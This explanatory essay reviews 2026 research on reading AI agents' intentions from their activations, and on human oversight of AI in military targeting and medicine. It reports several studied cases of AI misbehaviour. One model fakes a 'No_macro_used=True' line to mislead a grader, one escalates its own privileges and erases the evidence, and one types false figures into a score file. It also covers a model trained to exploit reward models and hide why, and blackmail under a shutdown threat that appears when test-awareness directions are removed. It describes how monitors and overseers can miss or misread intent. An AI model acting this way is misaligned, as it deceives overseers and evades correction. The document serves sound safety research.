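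They also looked at when this information appears, using the larger Gemma-2-9B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, text decoded just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the next paragraph's topic, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break. The model apparently did most of its planning for a paragraph when it reached the break before it. If agents work the same way, activations from the disk agent's second turn may contain nothing about what it will delete in its sixth. But these are small models. Recent ones work on far longer tasks and can do more without writing anything down, so they may plan further ahead.

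### A good predictor can be a poor lever

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also studied GPT-OSS-20B in a maze, this time with a locked door and a key. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and forced it to choose a direction. The forced choice changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. For 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model committed to a move in the text. The forced choice had nearly always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens.

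This method requires interrupting a copy of the agent and making it answer, but it doesn't require a probe. The researchers then trained a readout to predict how settled the choice was from the activations of the last dozen tokens before each interruption. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for predictions based only on the length of the reasoning.

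They tried to change the move by editing the same activations:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases. A random direction of the same size did exactly as well.
- Replacing a small part of the activations with the matching part from a run that favoured another move never produced that move.
- Replacing the activations for the whole stretch of up to 12 tokens produced the other move in 20.8 percent of cases.

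Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that another check of the grid showed its second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases even if that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

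Okcu and colleagues failed to steer the model, but they say their results do not show that it ignores the information. The readout predicted how settled the choice was rather than which move the model would make, so there was no strong reason to expect the same activations to control the move. The problem may also be with the edits, since nobody has found a direction that does steer this model in this task. In the earlier maze study, Arghal and colleagues found that editing a single layer had no effect, but editing all layers at once could change the model's actions. The choice may be spread over so many layers and tokens that a small edit does little.

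An invented example shows how a probe can predict an action without finding its cause. Suppose two numbers in the disk agent's activations differ before deletions. The first, *d*, drives the action, and the agent deletes something whenever *d* is above zero. The second, *m*, registers that the user has mentioned a full disk. That usually goes with deletion, but the agent doesn't use *m* to choose. The averages are:

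- before deletions: d = 1, m = 10
- before other calls: d = −1, m = −10

A probe could predict very well by relying almost entirely on *m*, which has the larger signal. But adding 20 to *m* alone does not change the agent's behavior. Adding the difference of means, (2, 20), also raises *d* from −1 to 1, and the agent deletes the folder. So when adding a difference of means changes the action, this shows that something in that direction drives the action, but it may not be the part the probe relies on.

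*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model, Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe for true and false statements into separate features. When they removed features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output, up to 27 percent of the outputs flipped. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of tests of seven ways to choose a steering direction, including using a probe's own weights. All seven changed the model's output, but none changed it in the intended way.

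A probe can also correctly detect something that the agent doesn't act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would need a tool to answer a question correctly. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models of up to 70 billion weights, yet the models often called tools for questions they could have answered without them. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained one probe for whether a model needed a tool and another for whether it would call one. In the late layers the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a push along one would hardly change the reading on the other. On arithmetic questions, the four models' tool use didn't match their need in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of cases, so an overseer who had only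 the probe for need would often be wrong about the next action.

Overseers can still use a probe whose direction is not useful for steering if they can influence the agent another way. Sun and colleagues probed the model's activations and used the result to choose the opening sentence of its reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by only 1.7 percent.

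### From tool calls to deletions

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 24 billion weights, because researchers outside the big companies can record and edit their activations. Developers could run the same tests on their strongest models. Until they publish the results, we can only guess whether decisions are easier to read in those models because they are represented more clearly, or harder to read because they are spread more widely.

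The choices were also simple. The agent with the full disk calls a tool on nearly every turn, so a probe that predicts tool calls would give the same warning whether the agent was about to list the folders or delete one. An overseer needs to know which command is coming and what it will affect. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether their direction influences the choice of tool or its arguments. In the maze, with only four actions available, the best predictions of the next move were right about two thirds of the time.

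Averaging the activations before deletions instead could lose any trace of their purpose. Suppose that before every deletion the activations contain a shared part, *d*. When the agent wants to free space they also contain a part *r*, and when it wants to remove its logs they contain the opposite, −*r*. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the average is

½(d + r) + ½(d − r) = d

and the part that differs with the purpose has cancelled out.

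## Can the purpose behind an action be read and altered?

A researcher needs labelled examples to build a probe that separates deletions meant to free space from deletions meant to destroy logs, and so must already have thought of destroying logs as a possible purpose. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that describe activations in words without such labels. An overseer using either method might find a purpose that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have also used both methods to change what a model does.

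### From activations to sentences and back

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. The *verbaliser* describes an activation vector in English, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the vector from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made both from copies of the model they wanted to study.

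An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

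The main training has no model answers. The verbaliser describes an activation *h*, the reconstructor turns the description into a vector *ĥ*, and the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. Descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors get a higher reward, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write similar ones. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start keeps the text readable.

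Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructor's loss is 0.3 and guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0, the share is 0.7. The share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start alone and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished pairs.

### Why a false description can still work

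The loss compares two vectors and does not check whether the description is true. A false description can still pick out the right thing, as when someone at a party points out a guest as "the man drinking champagne" though his glass contains ginger ale. The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a description that leads to a good reconstruction has identified the activation but may still be wrong about what the activation does.

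*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers started a pair from entirely implausible descriptions. The pair reconstructed activations nearly as well as pairs with a normal start, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A verbaliser's output therefore depends heavily on its warm start, which for the Claude models was another model's guesses. If Opus 4.5 tends to report scheming where there is none, the verbaliser may have learned to do the same.

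The descriptions of Claude's activations don't seem to be in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. But the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentions. Recurring themes are more reliable than single details. Deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect is of little use for checking a particular statement.

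These checks cover statements about the text the model was processing, which anyone can verify by reading that text. The statements an overseer most needs to check, such as that a model "wants to avoid detection", can't be verified this way.

### Changing a plan by editing its description

One way to test a description is to alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference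 between the two resulting vectors.

The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The result shows that something in the edited direction affects the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a plan. The new description contained the word "mouse" and may have just made that word more likely.

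Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so.

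Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector might work like a new line in the prompt, so the model may be representing its instructions rather than a belief of its own. That seems right, but it matters less to an overseer who wants to know why the model chose an even number, because the choice depended on the reward either way. The bigger problem is that small changes to the prompt altered how often the model followed the formula, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

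Anthropic has also used descriptions to interpret actions whose purpose was unclear. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's text never mentioned this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised this deletion, which could have been ordinary tidying, as an attempt to avoid detection.

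A single description can also suggest the wrong purpose. When researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but these appeared only as the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used another method to trace the causes of the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

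### Searching for a planted purpose

To measure how often a method finds the right purpose, researchers need a model whose purpose they already know. Marks and colleagues had made one by training Claude Haiku 3.5 to please reward models, which companies often use to score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why, so users see many odd habits that all serve one hidden purpose.

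Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditor AI built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and examine its activations. The auditor won if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented faults in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

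Those tools included sparse autoencoders, which found features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not for the purpose behind them. Natural language autoencoders didn't help auditors find significantly more habits, but they did help connect a habit with its purpose. They added nothing when auditors could limit their search to the collection of texts that contained the invented documents, because searching it for "reward model" turned up the study almost at once.

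An auditor that wins 13 percent of the time could try again. If ten audits were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75.

Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. Every audit in this test also had a hidden purpose to find, so the win rates don't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

The search's success also depended on which layer the verbaliser read. The successful verbaliser read activations from just before the middle of the network. Verbalisers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the reward model. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there, but an auditor looking for an unknown purpose would have no such guide.

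### Asking an activation a question

An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To train one, researchers need questions about activations whose answers they already know. For instance, they can take activations from a conversation in which the user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, then ask the oracle how the assistant is engaging the user. An overseer could ask an oracle whether the agent with the full disk is trying to destroy its logs, instead of waiting for a description to mention them.

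Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalisers into oracles that answer questions, and found that small changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented reasons. For example, when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one said that a name had been chosen because it was memorable. A question about the logs suggests an answer that the oracle can then make sound plausible, so a verbaliser that mentions the logs without such a cue provides better evidence than an oracle that was asked about them.

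### Silent suspicion of a test

In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used descriptions of the model's activations to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express in its text. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model declined to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

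To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response, and counted the model as aware in a transcript if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it had never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent in real conversations.

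The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. If one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, a transcript with 50 descriptions and no awareness would still have a chance of 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent, of counting as aware. The measure can also miss awareness, and in the blackmail test it detected less than the model expressed openly in its writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare conditions.

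They checked that the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. It fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts Claude rewrote to look more like real requests. Šekrst and Geld reply that all this would also happen if the activations represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. One description that was counted as showing awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", supports their objection. A model might recognise that format without believing that it is being tested, as a person can recognise an exam question outside an exam. Researchers have to remove the suspicion to find out whether it affects what a model does.

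### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removed it with the Jacobian lens. This method gives a ranked list of single words for any activation, and it works as follows:

1. While a model processes a text, calculate how a tiny change in an activation would change the final layer, both at that point and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian.
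2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation *h* by *J*, then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for each word.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where *norm* rescales the vector, *W* gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

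Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose the same small change raises the score for "delete" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and changes the score for "Tuesday" by +6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0. Even if the model isn't about to say "delete", the lens would connect the direction of this change with that word, because the change generally makes the model more likely to say it.

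The lens gives a direction in the activations for each word. The few directions active at a time in the middle layers make up the J-space described earlier, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

To test whether Claude uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one for another. Claude normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. They also made 192 swaps to test whether the same change could redirect answers to different questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of the 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength,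 it worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

Another swap changed a planned rhyme. The model was going to complete a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light" before the model wrote the line, it ended the line with "morning light". It also changed "coming" to "morning" to suit the new rhyme, as it should if it chooses earlier words to lead up to it.

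Routine work doesn't depend on these directions. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If a harmful habit became as practised as writing Spanish, the lens might not reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring these words would be enough to make a model safe.

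### Planted purposes in single words

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the Haiku model with the hidden purpose. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words on ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a version without the planted purpose.

They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked for a routine program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as its answer began. These words suggest a malicious purpose, but they had also appeared earlier in training, when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. The lens may therefore show what a model has learned to associate with its situation as well as what it intends to do.

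A list of words also lacks grammar. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that produced them, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflected an aim to make the figures look plausible, but it could equally reflect doubt about whether they did. Chalmers raised the same difficulty about "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

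### The blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story much like the one about Kyle. The model works as an email assistant and discovers that the executive who intends to shut it down that day is having an affair. The story tests whether the model will use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

The researchers applied the lens while the model was still reading. As it read the emails about the affair, the top words included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". "Threat" and "survival" appeared at the announcement of the shutdown. Just before the model's turn to respond, the list included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The words "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early in the prompt.

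The model's activations on the prompt don't depend on what it goes on to write, so the words in that list come before every response to the prompt, good or bad. They show that the model had recognised an opportunity for blackmail, but not that it planned to take it. In 180 ordinary runs, 30 on each of six versions of the story, the model never attempted blackmail, so a monitor that treated "leverage" and "threatening" as an intention to blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

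The researchers then listed 28 words and parts of words related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding directions from the model's middle layers and ran the six versions again. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the story as a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7 percent, up from none. In one of these runs, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option.

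The ordinary runs would have given the model a perfect score. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. An overseer who infers good intentions from such a score assumes that the model would have refused for the same reasons in a real case, and in some runs that assumption is apparently false.

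The same experiment also contains evidence for good intentions. The altered model still refused in 93 percent of runs, and in the large majority it gave ethical reasons, such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Most of its refusals therefore did not depend on suspecting a test, though given the earlier evidence on written reasoning, the ethical reasons it stated may not be its real ones.

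The 13 runs have more than one explanation. The model may refuse to blackmail because it suspects that someone is watching, or because a fictional shutdown gives it nothing to gain. Removing "fake" and "fictional" takes away both reasons at once. To separate them, researchers could tell the model that the shutdown is real and that its makers will read every message. If it still refused, fear of being watched would be the better explanation.

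The 7 percent figure also doesn't predict what would happen in real use, because a deployed model has all its activations intact and would form its own impression of whether a situation was real. Removing 28 directions may also have weakened other reasoning, since words such as "hypoth" and "simulate" could help the model think through consequences. Removing 28 unrelated directions from the same layers would help rule that out.

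### Training a different purpose

Editing activations changes a single run, but Gurnee and colleagues also tried to give a model lasting reasons for behaving honestly. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained it to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The training never rewarded it for doing the tasks differently.

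In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test cast it as an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had secretly created one, and now had to report on its progress. On a scale where 1 is an outright lie, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, a set of role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now appeared in the lens more often. Removing 176 of the directions for such words returned the score for the false bug to 0.22, so nearly all of that improvement depended on them. In the role-plays, removing 63 raised the score only to 0.23, so part of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. The method works on a model's general dispositions in advance, so it wouldn't help someone about to approve a suspicious command. Developers who use it also can't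 take the word "honest" in the lens as proof of honesty, because their training put it there. In this case, the test scores showed that behaviour had changed too.

### What it costs to look

A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every step of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every step becomes impractical at roughly that scale. One of the Hugging Face agents' longer transcripts, at 3 million tokens, would take 1.5 billion tokens to describe.

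Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging neighbouring activations before describing them. This made it easier to detect when a model had invented a fact, because signs of the invention ran through the whole passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared mostly at one point. If an agent represents its purpose only briefly, averaging could hide it.

The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* reports that monitoring with a small list of words adds almost no computation to running a model. An overseer could therefore use the lens on everything and the verbaliser only on what the lens flags, but this would miss any purpose that has no single-word name.

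### Checking a reading when nobody knows the answer

Agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens connected them with "fictional" and "simulation". The scores tracked the verbaliser's output on whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, with an AUROC of 0.853. In a comparison of auditor AIs on 18 statements about Opus 4.6's thinking, those using the lens did about as well as those using the verbaliser on four of six transcripts. But the researchers took the correct answers from the earlier study of verbalisers, so the comparison measures whether the methods agree rather than whether either is right, and both could be responding to artificial wording.

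Outside researchers have begun to test the lens on open models. *JLence*, a project on GitHub, rebuilt the method from its description for small Qwen and Gemma models and checked the calculations independently. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt on a much older and smaller model. The model's size could be the reason, since Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space depends on size. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens is finding something significant but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because it requires access to the model's activations.

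Work from autumn 2026 has made descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training goal so that a description must pick out the range of activations that fit it instead of a single vector. This curbed the growth of invented details in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a judge model rewards true statements about the text and penalises false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A judge can only reward statements it can check, so statements about purposes may not improve along with statements about the text.

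Bazzani and Mossing also tested a case much closer to purpose. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they reran it without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge model then had to identify the cause from a description of the activations. Its accuracy didn't increase after the first 100 steps of training, and none of the improvements to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders and several other methods did no better than reading the transcript.

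One explanation they suggest is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent's intent depends on whether it would still act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If activations lack this information, even a perfect description of them just before a deletion might not reveal the deletion's purpose.

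Both methods would still be useful for deciding what to test. If a description of the disk agent's activations mentioned avoiding a review of its logs, the overseer could hold the command and run Ward and colleagues' test on a copy of the machine without the logs. The test would give better evidence of the agent's purpose than the description, but the overseer might not have thought to remove the logs without the description.

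## Could overseers use such readings in war, medicine and other high-stakes work?

To hold a suspicious command while someone tests a copy of the machine, overseers need time and access to the model, and many have neither. How much they have of each depends on the rules they work under and how many decisions reach them in a day.

### What the rules ask of the overseer

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon may still select and engage targets without a person approving each attack if senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review. But a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under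 the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Parts of the directive come close to addressing Maoz's concern. Technologies and data sources must be "explainable by relevant personnel", and a weapon must attack in line with "commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask for instructions. But these are people's intentions, not the weapon's, and the relevant personnel could be engineers who are not present when an operator approves a strike.

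The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it, and DiNapoli describes a regulatory gap for AI in target development. The planner in Maoz's drone example could therefore face weaker rules than the drone.

On 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

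Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about what an overseer needs. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

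The act exempts military systems but covers many medical devices that contain AI. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes as weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court in March 2026. Human Rights Watch also reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment, though the official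 quoted in June said people were still in the loop.

The June memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it makes the government's side of the argument general policy. It orders agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify one without approval. Unless they grant a temporary waiver, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the policy.

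The dispute is about whether a person decides, regardless of what that person knows, so someone who approved every strike without reading the details would satisfy a ban on weapons with no human involvement. The memorandum matters more for Maoz's proposals because it affects who could run a monitor. OpenAI can pause its own agents when a monitor detects something worrying, but a company able to do the same to a military system would seem to have the power that the memorandum forbids. The military would have to run the monitor itself, with access to the model's activations, or accept one that can only send warnings.

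### How long a person has for each decision

Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical 50 teams had shared the approvals and worked round the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per attack. Planners also choose many targets before a war begins, so the rate of attacks gives only a rough idea of how long anyone spent on a decision.

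More direct testimony comes from Gaza. Hill and Gerras (2026), in the Army War College article mentioned earlier, quote two people who used Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets. One said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The other described a queue of 36,000 more targets. One person could review that many in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 6,000 hours, or about three working years, at ten minutes each.

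An operator working at Lavender's 20-second pace and reading 250 words a minute could read about 83 words. A natural language autoencoder's description of a single activation is roughly 375 words long and would take a minute and a half. The operator could use a warning light or a single sentence, but not the readings researchers study.

Hill and Gerras expect operators who fall behind to change the system's settings without permission. They might reduce the information shown with each recommendation or let the AI handle more decisions alone. A display of the planner's intentions would be an obvious thing to turn off. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

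Doctors often have more time, and they can examine the patient. Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital beds recommends sending someone home. It may have judged the patient well enough to leave, or it may have given too much weight to freeing the bed. A doctor can find out whether the patient is well without knowing the agent's reason. A reading that included the bed would still help the doctor choose which discharges to check more carefully.

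### What people do with a machine's advice

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) regards automation bias as the chief danger of military AI and argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Experiments in medicine show that automation bias can have a large effect.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

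*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations helped 457 hospital clinicians notice bad AI advice, and found no clear benefit. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73 percent of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. In some cases those parts had nothing to do with the illness, which should have exposed the bias. This group's accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

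This experiment is the closest of these to Maoz's proposal, because the clinicians had a kind of reading from inside the model. It helped them little. A sentence such as "relies on damage to the hospital" is much easier to interpret than a coloured patch on an X-ray, so intention readings could help more. But a fluent sentence could also mislead people more when the reading is wrong.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed volunteers images of targets in a simulated drone mission. The volunteers classified each target as an enemy or a civilian, then heard the opinion of a robot that disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their judgement, which made them much less accurate. The volunteers weren't soldiers and nobody was at risk, so the size of the effect may be different in a real command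 post.

Training may change how much operators over-rely on AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore increase operators' over-reliance.

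### How many alarms would be real

Overseers would probably see intention readings as alarms. In the following invented case, 10 of 10,000 proposed actions have a harmful aim. A detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That makes about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real, and one harmful action goes unflagged. At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews take about 18 hours. The table shows how the result depends on the detector, how rare harmful aims are and whether a second check is used. All the figures are invented.

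| Arrangement | Alarms | Real | Share real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 109 | 9 | 8% | 1 |
| Only 1 harmful action in 10,000 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Detector catches 99% | 110 | 9.9 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% | 1 |
| Second check on flagged actions only | 18 | 8.1 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Two detectors, either can raise an alarm | 209 | 9.9 | 5% | 0.1 |

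When harmful aims are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms come from harmless actions. If one aim in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer might handle a hundred alarms without seeing a real one. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would remove most of the alarms, while catching more harmful actions would barely change what the reviewer sees.

The second check in the table examines only the 109 flagged actions. It catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 10 percent of the others flagged. It saves reviewers about 15 hours but lets one more harmful action through, on average. Running two detectors on every action misses fewer harmful actions but raises twice as many alarms. An army worried about one catastrophic strike should prefer the two detectors if it has enough reviewers, while a hospital with thousands of routine decisions might choose the second check.

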